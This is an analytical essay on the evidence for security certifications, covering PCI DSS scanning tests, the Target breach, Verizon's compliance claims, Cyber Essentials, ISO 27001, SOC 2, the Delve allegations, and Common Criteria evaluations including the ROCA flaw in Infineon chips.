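| Scanning company | On the council's list? | Flaws detected (of 29) | Flaws left after passing |
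|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner 2 | Yes | 21 | 7 |
| Scanner 5 | Yes | 16 | 15 |
| Scanners 1 and 4 | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| Scanner 6 | No | 16 | 20 |
| Scanner 3 | No | 7 | 25 |

Scanners 1 and 4 share a row because one company ran its scans on the other's system. They gave the same results, but one charged $2,995 a year and the other $495.

Even Scanner 2, the strictest, left seven flaws, all of which a shop is supposed to fix before passing. No company noticed that customers' login details could travel over an unencrypted connection, or found the two login forms through which an attacker could send commands to the shop's database.

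Some of these failures were technical. The scanners each sent the shop between 24,000 and 147,000 requests, so they were testing for such flaws. The researchers also tried four general website scanners, which together found only one of the two faulty login forms.

Other failures came from leniency. All six companies noticed that the shop's database was reachable from the internet, which is a reason to fail a shop under the council's guidelines. Only two demanded a fix. The other four reported it as a minor point and passed the shop. The council could solve this problem by enforcing its own guidelines, but better technology would not solve it.

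Planting the flaws let the researchers test the scanners themselves. A flaw found in a real shop that has passed may have appeared after the scan, or the merchant may have kept part of its system out of the scan. Neither explanation applies here, because the researchers controlled the shop and knew about every flaw in it.

The council uses a similar test. To join its list, a company must find flaws on a test site that the council supervises, so the four approved companies had presumably all passed. But they knew they were being examined, and a company can tune its scanner to the flaws on a site that seldom changes. The council told the researchers that it updates its test sites to prevent this.

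Five separate scanning systems are too few to show how the whole industry performs, or whether approved companies do better than others. The researchers also withheld the companies' names, partly because some companies forbid customers to publish test results. Merchants therefore can't use the study to choose a strict scanner.

### What 1,203 live shops looked like

Rahaman and colleagues then wrote a scanner that could check live websites for 17 of the 29 flaws without disrupting them. In May 2019 they ran it on 1,203 sites that took card payments. Of those sites, 1,031 (86%) had at least one flaw that should have stopped them from passing, and 520 (43%) had two or more.

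Much of the 86% comes from one flaw, found on 760 sites, where pages loaded code from elsewhere without checking whether it had been altered. An attacker who tampers with this code can copy card numbers as customers type them, but doing so takes some effort, and the researchers rated the flaw as medium severity. Between 43% and 66% of the sites would still have failed without this flaw, judging from the published counts.

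The more easily exploited flaws were less common. The scanner found 169 sites (14%) that did not redirect visitors to an encrypted connection and 112 (9%) that ran outdated remote-access software with known vulnerabilities. Another 59 left their database port open to the internet. None of the 59 were among the 288 most popular sites in the sample, but 27 were among the 105 least popular.

The flaws are almost certainly real, because a manual check of the results for 100 sites found only one false alarm. The researchers assumed that most of the shops had passed a scan, since banks require it, but some shops may never have sent their bank a scan report, and the bank may never have asked for one. The 86% therefore measures how poorly the whole system is enforced, and only the planted flaws show how much of that is due to the scanners. Neither experiment checked whether thieves had stolen any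 cards.

### The Target breach

The best-known failure of the standard involved Target, one of the largest American retailers. The security company Trustwave certified Target as compliant on 20 September 2013, according to written answers Target's finance chief gave the US Senate (Mulligan (2014), in *Written Questions for the Record of Chairman Leahy for John J. Mulligan*). Attackers were inside Target's network less than eight weeks later.

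The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) reconstructs the attack from press reports and expert analyses, so some details are uncertain. The attackers apparently began with Fazio Mechanical Services, a small refrigeration contractor that billed Target through an online system. They infected Fazio's computers by email and stole its login details. Fazio used a free anti-malware program, meant for individuals, that did not monitor its computers in real time.

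The attackers used Fazio's login to enter Target's network on 12 November. They tested their malware on a few cash registers, and by 30 November they had installed it on most of Target's registers. The malware copied card data from each register's memory just before encryption.

Target's security software detected the attack and sent urgent alerts on 30 November and again when the attackers updated their malware in early December. Target's security staff did not act on the alerts, and they had not allowed the software to delete malware automatically. The stolen data began leaving the network on 2 December. Target learned of the breach ten days later, from the Department of Justice.

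The attackers took the details of 40 million cards, along with names, addresses or other contact details for up to 70 million customers. Thieves sold the card data online to buyers who could use it to make counterfeit cards. The breach cost Target at least $248 million, according to figures in the Congressional Research Service's *The Target and Other Financial Data Breaches*.

The standard required a second login step, such as a code sent to a phone, for remote access to the payment network. But the billing system that Fazio used was not part of that network, so Target could leave out the second step there and still comply. The attackers may also have used a default account that came with a piece of software. The standard requires merchants to remove such accounts, so if they did, either the assessor missed the account or Target added it after the assessment.

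Assessors could not have predicted in September that staff would ignore alerts in November, but the network's layout is unlikely to have changed much in that time. KrebsOnSecurity (2015) obtained the results of an investigation that Target commissioned from Verizon days after the breach. The investigators found that nothing would have stopped an intruder inside the network from reaching every cash register in every store.

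A single breach is little evidence of how often certified merchants are breached, but Target was not an isolated case. Digital Transactions described it at the time as the latest in a growing list of retailers and payment processors that had passed their annual inspection and reported a breach within a year.

### Has a compliant company ever suffered a breach?

The industry responds to such cases by saying that the companies were no longer compliant when the attackers struck. The main source for this claim is Verizon, a telecoms company that both assesses merchants and investigates breaches. Its *2017 Payment Security Report Executive Summary* (2017) covers nearly 300 card breaches that Verizon investigated between 2010 and 2016, and states that none of the companies was fully compliant at the time. eWeek reported that Verizon made the same claim in 2018 about the previous 14 years.

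This is partly true, because compliance often lapses. Verizon found that nearly half of companies that pass an assessment fall out of compliance within a year. The assessor who spoke to Stevens and colleagues said that companies often put off repairs, then assign one or two people to them full-time for the 30 to 40 days before an inspection.

But the claim is also very hard to refute. An ordinary assessment lasts a week or two and checks a sample of systems. An investigator who arrives after a breach can follow the attacker's path to whatever failed, and one failed control out of hundreds makes a company non-compliant. Since almost every breach involves some failure, investigators will find almost every breached company non-compliant, including companies that an ordinary assessor would have passed.

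Whether a merchant is found compliant also affects who pays for a breach. Target told investors that its liability depended partly on whether courts found that it had complied. In the same filing, quoted in the Star Tribune's *Target expects challenge from card companies over data breach*, Target said it expected the card networks' investigator to claim that it had not, even though it had passed an assessment that autumn.

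Verizon's own numbers suggest that the stricter test matters. Between 2012 and 2016, the share of companies that were fully compliant at an interim check rose from 11% to 55%, averaging about a third. If compliance made no difference and the 300 breached companies were otherwise typical, about 100 of them should have been compliant. For the true number to be zero, compliance would have to prevent nearly every breach. But Verizon itself warns that controls are seldom fully effective and that passing an assessment does not mean a company is secure.

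An older figure is also hard to reconcile with the 2018 claim that no breached companies were compliant. Prince (2010), in *Verizon: PCI-Compliant Businesses See Fewer Data Breaches*, reported Verizon's finding that breached companies were 50% less likely to be compliant than its ordinary clients, of whom 22% were compliant when first examined. That implies that roughly 11% of the breached companies were compliant, during years that the 2018 claim also covers.

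A change in Verizon's definition of compliance would explain this. In another article, eWeek reports that none of the breached companies Verizon investigated over 11 years was compliant at the time of the breach, but 11% had been compliant at some point. Verizon may have counted such companies as compliant in 2010 but not later.

A fairer test would give assessors the records of breached and unbreached companies without telling them which were which. Even that test would not show whether merchants that pass their assessments suffer fewer breaches than those that don't. A bank most needs to know this, because it can see whether a merchant has passed but not whether it has since fallen out of compliance.

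### Evidence that the standard helps

Verizon's reports show that breached companies had worse security than the companies it assessed routinely. In the clearest comparison, Verizon reported that 80% of the companies it examined after a breach failed the requirement to protect stored card data, compared with 23% of those it assessed in 2016. Channel Futures' *3 Takeways from Verizon's 2017 Payment Security Report* reports that breached companies did worse on 10 of the 12 main requirements.

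Hindsight alone probably can't explain such a large gap on stored data. But companies that hire Verizon to assess them may already be more careful than others, and that could explain much of the difference. The 2010 figure, taken at face value, would mean that compliant companies had a little under half the breach risk of the rest, but it has the same weakness. Verizon also has an interest in the result because it sells compliance services.

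The standard does seem to cover the right subjects. *Verizon Once Again Reports Widespread Shortfalls in Payment Card Industry Data Security* (2011), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary of the following year's report, notes that several layers of controls address each of the most common attack methods. It adds that Verizon drew no broader conclusions from comparing breached companies with others.

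The most striking fraud figures concern chip cards, a change in technology that makes stolen card data less useful. Mulligan cited industry estimates that British losses from lost and stolen cards fell by 67% after 2004, and that Canadian losses from copied cards fell by 72% between 2008 and 2012. These are simple before-and-after figures, and they leave out fraud that may have moved online, where a thief doesn't need the chip. The United States had also adopted chip cards by 2018, but thieves still compromised 60 million American cards that year, according to a company report that Rahaman and colleagues cite.

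### Faults in the standard itself

A merchant could also follow every control and still be vulnerable because the controls were inadequate. Stevens and colleagues looked for such faults by reading three American security standards line by line, assuming that an organisation did exactly what each required. The three were the card standard, the tax authority's rules for protecting tax data, and a standard for electricity companies.

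At least three experienced security researchers read each standard, and they kept only the problems they all agreed on. They found 148 problems, 46 of them in the card standard. They rated eight of the 46 as high risk, 22 as moderate and 16 as low.

The researchers then asked four experts who worked with the three standards to review 49 of the problems, and the experts rejected only three. One expert, with 18 years' experience in payment security, reviewed 20 of the problems in the card standard, including all eight high-risk ones. That expert had seen 18 of the 20 in practice and thought the other two plausible.

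Most of the problems in the card standard were instructions too incomplete to ensure security. For example, a merchant had to hire testers to try to break into its systems, but the standard set no deadline for fixing the flaws they found and did not specify who should fix them. Its section on malware relied on antivirus software, which misses many attacks. Some of its rules discouraged good security. If a merchant used certain optional protections, an assessor had to carry out extra checks, so a merchant could avoid the risk of failing those checks by not using the protections.

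Security standards may not be meant as complete instructions, and *Above and Beyond* (Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues, 2022) notes that many organisations add measures of their own to fill the gaps. But a company that wants only to pass has no reason to do more than the standards require, and all four experts in the earlier study had seen auditors use them as line-by-line checklists. That study doesn't show how many real breaches these faults caused, so it can't be used to estimate the coverage gap in the way the accessibility studies can.

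### What version 4.0 changed

The council replaced the old standard with version 4.0 on 1 April 2024, and merchants had until 31 March 2025 to comply with all of it. Version 4.0 adds 64 requirements and is the largest revision since 2004, according to Verizon (2023).

Some of the changes address problems that researchers had found. Merchants must now list and authorise every script on their payment pages, which addresses the unchecked code that Rahaman and colleagues found on 63% of shops. The group drafting the new version also told Stevens and colleagues that it had adopted their advice to apply the standard to a merchant's whole network. Under the old version, a merchant could pass with no security outside the part of its network that handled card data, a weakness similar to the one attackers exploited at Target.

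The new version also puts more weight on whether a control achieves its purpose. Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* (2024) reports that many companies under the old version took a "fire and forget" approach, in which they set up a control and never checked that it still worked. Verizon thought it was too early to tell whether version 4.0 would change that.

Companies were far from meeting the standard when its old version ended. Security Management's *Payment Problems* reported that the share fully compliant at interim checks fell from 55.4% in 2016 to 27.9% in 2019. In Verizon's 2024 report, only 47.6% met the requirement to test their security regularly in 2023, the lowest figure for any of the 12 requirements, so full compliance can't have been higher than that. The report's percentages are consistent with a sample of only 63 organisations, but regular testing had also come last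 in each of the previous nine years.

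## Security certificates for whole organisations

The card standard covers one kind of data, so companies that want to reassure customers about their security in general usually get a broader certificate. Three of the best known are ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard; SOC 2, an American accountant's report; and Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme. No general law requires them, but many large customers do.

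### What each scheme checks

ISO/IEC 27001 sets requirements for an information security management system, which is the set of policies, risk assessments and reviews that a company uses to decide what to protect and how. BSI (2024), a British body that sells certification, explains that a companion standard lists 93 safeguards, which companies apply according to their type of business. Two certified companies can therefore have very different defences.

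For SOC 2, a company describes the controls it has chosen to meet criteria written by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, and an independent accountant gives an opinion on them. A "type 1" report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A "type 2" report also covers whether the controls worked over a period of months.

Cyber Essentials is much closer to a pure checklist. It requires five technical controls: firewalls, secure configuration, limits on user accounts, malware protection, and prompt security updates. For the basic certificate, a company completes an online questionnaire, a board member signs it off, and an outside assessor reviews the answers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, the assessor also tests a sample of the company's systems. In the year to February 2024, 31,294 organisations obtained the basic certificate, and just under a third of them also obtained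 Plus.

| | ISO/IEC 27001 | SOC 2 | Cyber Essentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the assessor checks | A system for managing security risks | Controls the company chose | Five required controls |
| Who does the checking | An auditor from a certification body | An independent accountant | Basic: the company, with an outside review of its answers. Plus: an assessor who tests its systems |
| How often | Every three years, with annual audits in between | Usually every year | Every year |

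### How many flaws the five controls would stop

The Cyber Essentials list started from real attacks, Anne W writes in *A decade of Cyber Essentials* for the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's technical authority on cyber security. The NCSC's forerunner had investigated attacks on several large organisations and concluded that one or more of five basic controls would have stopped them.

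The government then paid researchers at Lancaster University to test the controls. They chose 200 flaws at random from public lists of software vulnerabilities for 2013 and 2014 (Such, Vidler and colleagues, 2015, *Cyber Security Controls Effectiveness*). For each flaw, they judged whether the controls would stop a remote attacker who used widely available tools. They also studied the networks of four small and medium-sized companies to see which flaws applied to them. *Basic Cyber Hygiene* (Such, Ciholas and colleagues) later reported the results for those companies.

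| Effect of the five controls | All 200 flaws | The 137 flaws that applied to at least one company |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped the attack | 131 (65.5%) | 95 (69.3%) |
| Partly stopped it | 61 (30.5%) | 40 (29.2%) |
| Did not stop it | 8 (4%) | 2 (1.5%) |

The 2015 report's summary states that the controls mitigated over 99% of the 200 flaws at the four companies. That figure includes flaws the controls only partly stopped; they fully stopped about two-thirds. For nearly all of the partly stopped flaws, the company stayed vulnerable until the software's maker released a fix. The *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), commissioned by the UK's technology department (DSIT), repeats the 99% figure without this qualification.

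Two-thirds is still a good result for five inexpensive measures, but the researchers worked it out on paper, without attacking the companies' networks, and they assumed that each company followed the rules almost perfectly. Their other finding, that none of the flaws would be stopped without the controls, seems to describe a company with no protection. Most companies already have some, such as antivirus software, so certification would add less protection than the difference between the two figures.

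The researchers also left out phishing, dishonest staff and attacks tailored to one target. In the UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026), 76% of medium-sized and large businesses reported phishing in the previous year, and 56% reported emails or messages impersonating the organisation or its staff. The five controls can block some of the malware in these messages, but they can't stop an employee from paying a false invoice. The controls therefore miss a larger share of real incidents than of software flaws.

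### What certified organisations say, and what insurers see

DSIT's evaluation compared 606 organisations that held or had held Cyber Essentials with 516 that never had. Of the certificate holders, 82% were confident that the controls protected them against common threats. However, the evaluators did not try to measure how many attacks succeeded, because attacks can be rare and organisations may not disclose them.

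Organisations without the certificate were about as confident in their understanding of security as those with it. The evaluators attributed this to overconfidence among the uncertified, but certified organisations may be overconfident too. Certified organisations were more worried about an attack, rating their concern at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 among the uncertified. The evaluators took this as a sign that the scheme raises awareness, but organisations that are already worried may be more likely to apply.

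The survey reached certificate holders mainly through the companies that had certified them, and the evaluators did not match the two groups in detail. Certificate holders also said they would very likely have adopted the controls anyway. If so, certification changed little at those organisations. The evaluators had considered surveying organisations before and after certification, which would have avoided some of these problems, but chose a design that took less time.

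Insurance claims are a much more direct measure of harm than opinions are. According to a figure cited by DSIT, based on 2022 data, organisations with Cyber Essentials made 80% fewer claims than others with the same insurance policy. In a speech on the scheme's tenth anniversary, published as the UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, the cyber security minister cited a newer figure of 92% as proof that the scheme works.

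The 92% figure is weaker evidence than that. According to Anne W, it comes from the provider of the free insurance that accompanies certification, which automatically covers £25,000 (CyberSmart, *Insurance Cover*). Organisations that pay for a policy may do so because they expect trouble, and they will probably remember to claim, while those that got one free with a certificate may forget they have it. Anne W's article doesn't give the number of claims or say whether the two groups were similar in size and industry.

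The controls alone could hardly explain a fall of 92%. Even with perfect adherence, they fully stopped only about two-thirds of the flaws in the Lancaster test, which left out phishing. Criminals may prefer old flaws that an update would fix, so the controls may stop a larger share of attacks than of flaws. Certified organisations probably do suffer less harm, but the published figures don't show how much of the difference existed before certification.

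National figures can't settle the question either. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* noted that the government was celebrating the scheme while cyberattacks in the country were at record highs. But fewer than 1% of eligible organisations had a certificate in early 2024, so even a very effective scheme would barely have affected the national total.

### ISO 27001 certificates and breaches

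Some research on ISO 27001 finds that a company's share price tends to rise when it announces its certification. This shows that investors welcome the certificate, perhaps because it brings in customers, but it does not show that certified companies suffer fewer breaches.

Claims about breaches also come from organisations that sell certification. One of them, PECB, published an article titled *No ISO 27001 certified companies among largest data breaches 2014 2015*. Even if that is correct, it is weak evidence that certification prevents breaches. By PECB's figures, only about 24,000 companies worldwide held the certificate in 2014, so a short list of large breaches could easily include none of them by chance. A certificate can also cover a single department or service, which makes it hard to decide whether a breached company counts as certified.

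DSIT's survey included 53 organisations that held ISO 27001 but not Cyber Essentials, and 42% of them said they met only some of the five basic controls. The sample is small, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, and some of these organisations may have had good reasons to use other measures. But a company can evidently have a certified system for managing security and still lack protections that the government considers basic.

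ISO 27001 may also suit large companies better than small ones. Such and colleagues cite earlier research that found medium-sized companies could not meet many of the standard's requirements. Any difference in breach rates between certified and uncertified companies could therefore be a selection effect.

### Why more security can go with more breaches

Companies often adopt security measures after an attack, which can make useful measures look harmful. In the UK government's longitudinal survey, organisations that had suffered a harmful incident by their first interview were more likely to have improved their adherence to the five Cyber Essentials controls by their second. A researcher who looked only at the second interview would find good security and a history of attacks in the same organisations.

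Gandal, Moore and colleagues address this problem in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, using survey data from Israeli firms. They use an instrumental variable, a factor that influences how many precautions a firm takes but affects its incidents only through those precautions. Differences in precautions caused by this factor can't be a response to an attack, so they give a less biased estimate of how precautions affect incidents.

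The researchers took their instrumental variable from survey questions about a cybersecurity directive. The method fails if the directive is related to incidents other than through firms' precautions, for example if firms that know about it are also better at noticing attacks. The working-paper version of *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents* states that its authors knew of no earlier econometric evidence that a firm's spending on defences makes an incident less likely, which much of the case for security certificates assumes.

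### Security tools in American hospitals

American hospitals are a good place to test whether it matters how an organisation adopts security measures. Federal law requires all of them to protect patient data, and researchers have detailed records of the technology they use.

Angst, Block and colleagues (2017), in *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, followed more than 5,000 hospitals from 2005 to 2013. For each year, they counted the security technologies each hospital used (up to ten, including firewalls, encryption and fingerprint scanners) and checked whether it had a publicly reported breach. Hospitals that used more of these technologies were more likely to have a reported breach, the opposite of what the researchers expected.

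Angst and colleagues explain this with the theory of decoupling. They used a statistical model to sort hospitals into two groups by how their risk of a breach changed over time. They called hospitals whose risk rose steeply "symbolic" adopters, which buy technology mainly to look responsible. They called those whose risk levelled off after 2006 "substantive" adopters, which make security part of their daily work. The symbolic adopters tended to be smaller, older, for-profit or religious, and to belong to smaller chains.

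The study is weak evidence for the theory, though the theory may be right. The researchers did not observe how any hospital used its technology. Their model sorted hospitals by their breach records, so the finding that symbolic adopters had more breaches over time is partly true by definition. The theory's predictions about which hospitals would fall into each group are a better test. They held for six of the seven characteristics the researchers examined. The exception was teaching hospitals, which they had expected to be symbolic adopters, but the opposite was true.

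More technology did not reduce breaches, even among substantive adopters. Among symbolic adopters, it was associated with a breach risk that grew over time. But a rough calculation from the published estimates suggests that the difference between the two groups' trends could easily be due to chance.

The breach count also overstates the number of separate incidents. When a hospital chain had a breach, the researchers counted one at every hospital in the chain, because most hospitals share patient records across their chain. They counted 938 breaches, including 9 in 2005, 202 in 2006 and 37 in 2007. A few incidents at large chains could explain the jump in 2006, and therefore much of the difference between the groups.

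Reverse causation is another possibility, because the main analysis used each hospital's average number of technologies over the whole period, including any it bought after a breach. Angst and colleagues tried several time lags and got much the same results, which makes this explanation less likely. Better technology may also uncover breaches that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. The researchers suggest that publicity about new security systems may attract hackers.

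Kwon and Johnson (2013) studied compliance itself in *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance*, using data from 243 hospitals. Among hospitals with mature security operations, breaches reduced compliance, but compliance did not affect actual security. This fits the idea that a list of requirements adds little where people already do security work well. However, the study measured how compliant hospitals believed they were, which may differ from what an inspector would find.

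The same researchers later studied the timing of security investments at 2,386 healthcare organisations from 2005 to 2009, a sample described in Temple University's *Week 13 Reading Summary (HK)*. Investments made before a breach were associated with fewer security failures and were more cost-effective than those made in response to one. Organisations that invest early may be better run, so the finding doesn't show that an early purchase would help a careless hospital. But it suggests that a certificate obtained in a hurry after a breach is a poor sign of how secure the company will be afterwards.

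### When the least trustworthy apply for the seal

A certificate can also attract the wrong applicants, a problem economists call adverse selection. Suppose any website can buy a seal of approval after a superficial check. Customers already trust a famous shop, so it gains little from the seal, but a dubious site gains a lot because the seal may persuade visitors to hand over their details. If the check doesn't keep dubious sites out, they will be overrepresented among the sites with a seal.

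In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, the economist Benjamin Edelman found this pattern among websites with a privacy seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known issuer. (He is not the Edelman who wrote *Working Law*.) He took an internet provider's list of more than 500,000 popular websites and looked up their safety ratings from a service called SiteAdvisor. His *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* reports that 5.4% of the sites with the seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others.

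The difference remained when Edelman allowed for a site's popularity and when he compared only complex commercial sites. The second check matters because the owner of a simple page that never asks for personal details has fewer ways to abuse visitors and less reason to buy a seal. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. SiteAdvisor rated safety in general, whereas TRUSTe certified how a site handled privacy, so a site could meet TRUSTe's rules and still get a bad rating from SiteAdvisor.

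TRUSTe (2006) rejected the conclusion, replying that 12% of applicants never earned the seal and that every certified site had to make changes first. Both claims are compatible with Edelman's figures. If a seal attracts bad sites and improves each of them a little, those sites may still be worse than the average site without a seal. The seal would then have reduced harm at those sites while misleading visitors who took it as a sign of safety.

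Edelman's data therefore show how useful the seal was to visitors judging a website, but do not show whether it changed how websites behaved. Only a little over 5% of the sites with a seal were rated untrustworthy, but a visitor who knew nothing else about a site would have been slightly safer choosing one without the seal.

The same thing could happen with security certificates if companies can choose a lenient assessor. A stricter check discourages careless companies from applying, because they would have to fix more to pass. Cyber Essentials Plus should therefore be a better sign of good security than the basic version, even if the testing itself never finds a fault. Comparing the insurance figures for the two versions would be a simple way to test this.

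### The allegations against Delve

Certificates are worth even less if nobody carried out the checks. In March 2026 an anonymous group accused Delve, a San Francisco company that sells software for automating compliance, of fabricating them. Investors had valued the company, founded in 2023, at $300 million.

The group, which called itself DeepDelver, was made up of former customers who had compared notes, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. They had a leaked spreadsheet linking to hundreds of draft reports and alleged that 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports they examined were nearly identical. In *Delve*, the group also alleged that the company Delve hosted web pages listing security measures that its customers had never put in place.

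IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) summarises the accusation that Delve generated false evidence for both SOC 2 and ISO 27001 and sent customers to audit firms that approved the reports without proper testing. If this is true, the company's own statement and the independent opinion on it both came largely from Delve.

Delve denied the allegations. Its chief executive, Karun Kaushik, called them "falsified" and "AI-generated", and the company said it was not an auditor and had never signed an audit report (Infinity Compliance, 2026). It attributed the similarities between reports to standard industry templates (Inc., *The Delve Scandal*).

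A shared template plausibly explains some of the similarity, because small software companies often run on the same cloud services and need the same controls, and drafts are likely to resemble one another more than finished reports do. But a template can't explain evidence of a test or a meeting that never took place. The allegation is that auditors signed what Delve had prepared, so Delve's statement that it never signed a report doesn't rebut it.

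Infinity Compliance reported that by early April, Delve had parted ways with Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed it. This shows that people around the company took the allegations seriously, but not whether they were true. An investigator could find out by checking the evidence in a sample of the final reports against the customers' own systems, much as DeLancey checked suppliers' accessibility forms against their products.

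The allegations show how little a buyer may notice, though not how common false SOC 2 reports are. Corporate Compliance Insights describes purchasing teams that demand the report, receive it and move on. If the report is wrong, the buyer's data is at risk. IANS warns that companies that relied on a flawed certificate may also be legally liable.

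## Security certificates for products

ISO 27001 and SOC 2 assess a company, whereas Common Criteria, an international standard in use since about 2000, assesses a single product, such as a passport chip or a router. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) reports that a certificate takes months or even years to obtain and can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. If outside assessment keeps flaws out of products, the effect should be visible in products that have passed such unusually demanding evaluations.

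### How a product gets its certificate

The vendor first writes a security target, a document that states which parts of the product the evaluation covers and which security requirements they must meet. Vendors usually start from a protection profile, a template for their type of product.

As *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) describes, the vendor then submits the target and supporting evidence to a private testing laboratory. The laboratory checks whether the evidence meets the target, runs its own tests and looks for vulnerabilities. The vendor chooses and pays the laboratory, which needs a government licence. A state body, such as Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, reviews the laboratory's report and issues the certificate.

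Certificates carry an assurance level from 1 to 7, and a plus sign means the product also met extra requirements. A higher level means more thorough checking of the claims in the security target, but those claims may still be modest. At the highest levels, the vendor must verify the product's specification mathematically, but not the code that implements it.

A security target can also exclude a threat from the evaluation by assuming it will not occur. Janovsky and colleagues cite a certified network camera whose evaluation assumed that attackers could not connect any device to its local network. A version of Windows reached level 4 on the assumption that its users were well managed and not hostile.

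### One version in one configuration

A certificate applies only to the exact version that the laboratory examined. For example, a 2015 German certificate reproduced in the sec-certs database covers two designs of an Infineon chip with version 1.02.013 or 2.00.002 of its RSA encryption library. A certificate is typically valid for five years, according to cryptovision's *Product Security*, but it covers only the product's security at the time of evaluation.

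If the vendor fixes a flaw, the repaired product is no longer the one the laboratory examined. A customer who must use certified products may then have to choose between a certified version with a known flaw and a safer, uncertified one. AI developers create a similar problem when they update a model after its assessment.

Common Criteria partly remedies this by letting the vendor add a minor change to an existing certificate through a "maintenance update", without repeating the whole evaluation. Janovsky and colleagues read 25 such updates for products with known vulnerabilities. One update fixed three flaws that were already public when the product was certified three years earlier. Another left a vulnerable feature in place and changed the instructions so that the feature would stay switched off. Several stated that a flaw was outside the evaluated part of the product, but gave the reasons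 only in a confidential report.

### The ROCA flaw

In 2017 researchers found a serious flaw, known as ROCA, in chips from the German manufacturer Infineon that held certificates at level 5+. The flaw was in how the chips made RSA keys, which people use to sign documents and prove their identity online.

An RSA key pair starts with two large secret prime numbers, *p* and *q*. Their product, *N*, is public, and the system is secure only if nobody can work out *p* and *q* from *N*. Chips usually find a prime by testing random numbers until one passes, which is slow on a smart card. Infineon used a shortcut, and Nemec, Sys and colleagues, in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, showed that all the primes it produced had the same form:

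*p* = *k* × *M* + (65537^*a* mod *M*)

*M* is a known number, the product of the first 39 or more primes, depending on the key's length. Only *k* and *a* vary. In a 512-bit key, each prime has 256 bits, but *k* has only 37 bits and *a* has 62. The chip therefore chose each prime from about 2^99 candidates instead of 2^256.

An attacker who guesses *a* correctly knows the remainder when *p* is divided by *M*. A method Don Coppersmith published in 1996 can then recover the whole prime, because it needs only about half of the prime's information. There are too many values of *a* to try, but the remainder provides more information than the method needs. The researchers therefore replaced *M* with one of its smaller divisors, which left few enough guesses to make the attack practical.

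Breaking a 2048-bit key, the length used on Estonian identity cards, would have cost about $20,000 on average and at most about $40,000 on rented computers. The attacker needed only the public key, not the card. Breaking one key on each of Estonia's 760,000 affected cards would have cost about $15 billion at the average price, so the realistic danger was to selected people whose signatures were worth forging.

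### How the flaw passed evaluation

Infineon's *Background Information on software update of RSA key generation function* states that the company began using the shortcut around 2010 after thorough reviews, and that the German office certified it without anyone finding a mathematical weakness.

In *From ROCA (Fun & troubles with RSA keypairs) to improved security certification*, Matyáš (2023), one of the researchers who found the flaw, suggests that the evaluation skipped a step. It covered the random number generator and the protection of the finished key, but apparently not how the chip turned random numbers into primes. If the list omitted that step, even a stricter laboratory following it might have missed ROCA.

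Secrecy made the flaw harder to find. Nemec and colleagues report that Infineon supplied the library for certification without its source code. They also criticise the scheme for awarding "points" when a product is hard for attackers to obtain, which gives vendors a reason to keep their designs secret. The researchers had no access to the code either, but found the pattern by generating many keys on the chips and analysing them statistically. A laboratory could have done the same.

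The security company RSA defended Infineon in *ROCA* (2017), arguing that it had probably been diligent and that the flaw was subtle. But after the researchers announced that a flaw existed, two other cryptographers worked out a faster attack within days, without seeing the paper. This suggests that specialists could have found the flaw if asked to examine that step. It doesn't prove negligence, because finding a flaw is much easier for someone who knows it is there.

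### Identity cards and certificates after ROCA

Nemec and colleagues estimated that the flaw affected at least tens of millions of devices. The Estonian Information System Authority's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018) puts the number at a billion chips or more, including some in identity documents from Slovakia, Spain, Taiwan and Brazil. Neither figure is a direct count, because other companies build the chips into their own products. Of the 41 laptop models the researchers tested, 10 had a security chip that produced weak keys.

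The researchers told Infineon about the flaw in February 2017. In June an official Austrian notice went to all EU members, but it named a company that used the chips, not Infineon, and the Estonian government did not realise its cards were affected until the researchers contacted it directly at the end of August. In November Estonia suspended the digital certificates (the files that link each key to its owner) on 760,000 cards. Estonian cardholders could update their cards online, while other countries revoked the certificates outright.

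The notice would have been hard to trace through the Common Criteria documents. Janovsky and colleagues traced the two products named in the notice to two certified Infineon chips, and those chips to more than a hundred other certificates. This did not lead them to the Estonian card, because it used a different certified chip with the same faulty library.

Infineon wrote a new version of the key generator and submitted it for certification. Public records don't include the reason a product's certificate ended, so a buyer can't tell whether it was a flaw. Janovsky and colleagues found 43 certificates that had lasted less than a year, and only two of them were for products with a published vulnerability. They infer that vendors mostly withdraw certificates early for reasons other than security flaws.

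Evaluators also missed a later flaw in Infineon's chips, EUCLEAK, for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations. After its discovery in 2024, the German office issued three new certificates for chips with repaired software, according to heise online's *EUCLEAK*. The office left it to companies that build the chips into their own products to inform their customers. EUCLEAK was less dangerous than ROCA because an attacker needed the device itself and expensive equipment.

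### Do stricter requirements go with fewer flaws?

Janovsky and colleagues collected the documents for 5,356 current and expired certificates. Their software matched the product names to the US government's National Vulnerability Database. In a manual check, 89% of the matches were correct. They found published vulnerabilities in 362 of the products, or about 7%.

The true share must be higher, because the software could match only 684 certificates to a product in the database. More than half of those 684 had a known vulnerability, but that figure is probably too high, since products often enter the database because someone has found a flaw in them.

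About 41% of the vulnerabilities were public before the product received its certificate. These cases are not necessarily failures by the laboratories, because the software could not detect whether the vendor had already fixed the flaw or excluded the affected part from the evaluation.

The researchers then tested whether products that met stricter requirements had fewer or milder vulnerabilities while their certificates were valid. A negative correlation means that they did.

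| Requirement | Correlation with number of vulnerabilities | Correlation with average severity |
|---|---|---|
| Overall assurance level | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| Vulnerability assessment | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Test coverage | −0.03 | −0.33 |
| Independent testing | −0.05 | −0.29 |
| Control of versions and changes | −0.08 | −0.35 |
| Procedures for fixing reported flaws | +0.06 | +0.14 |

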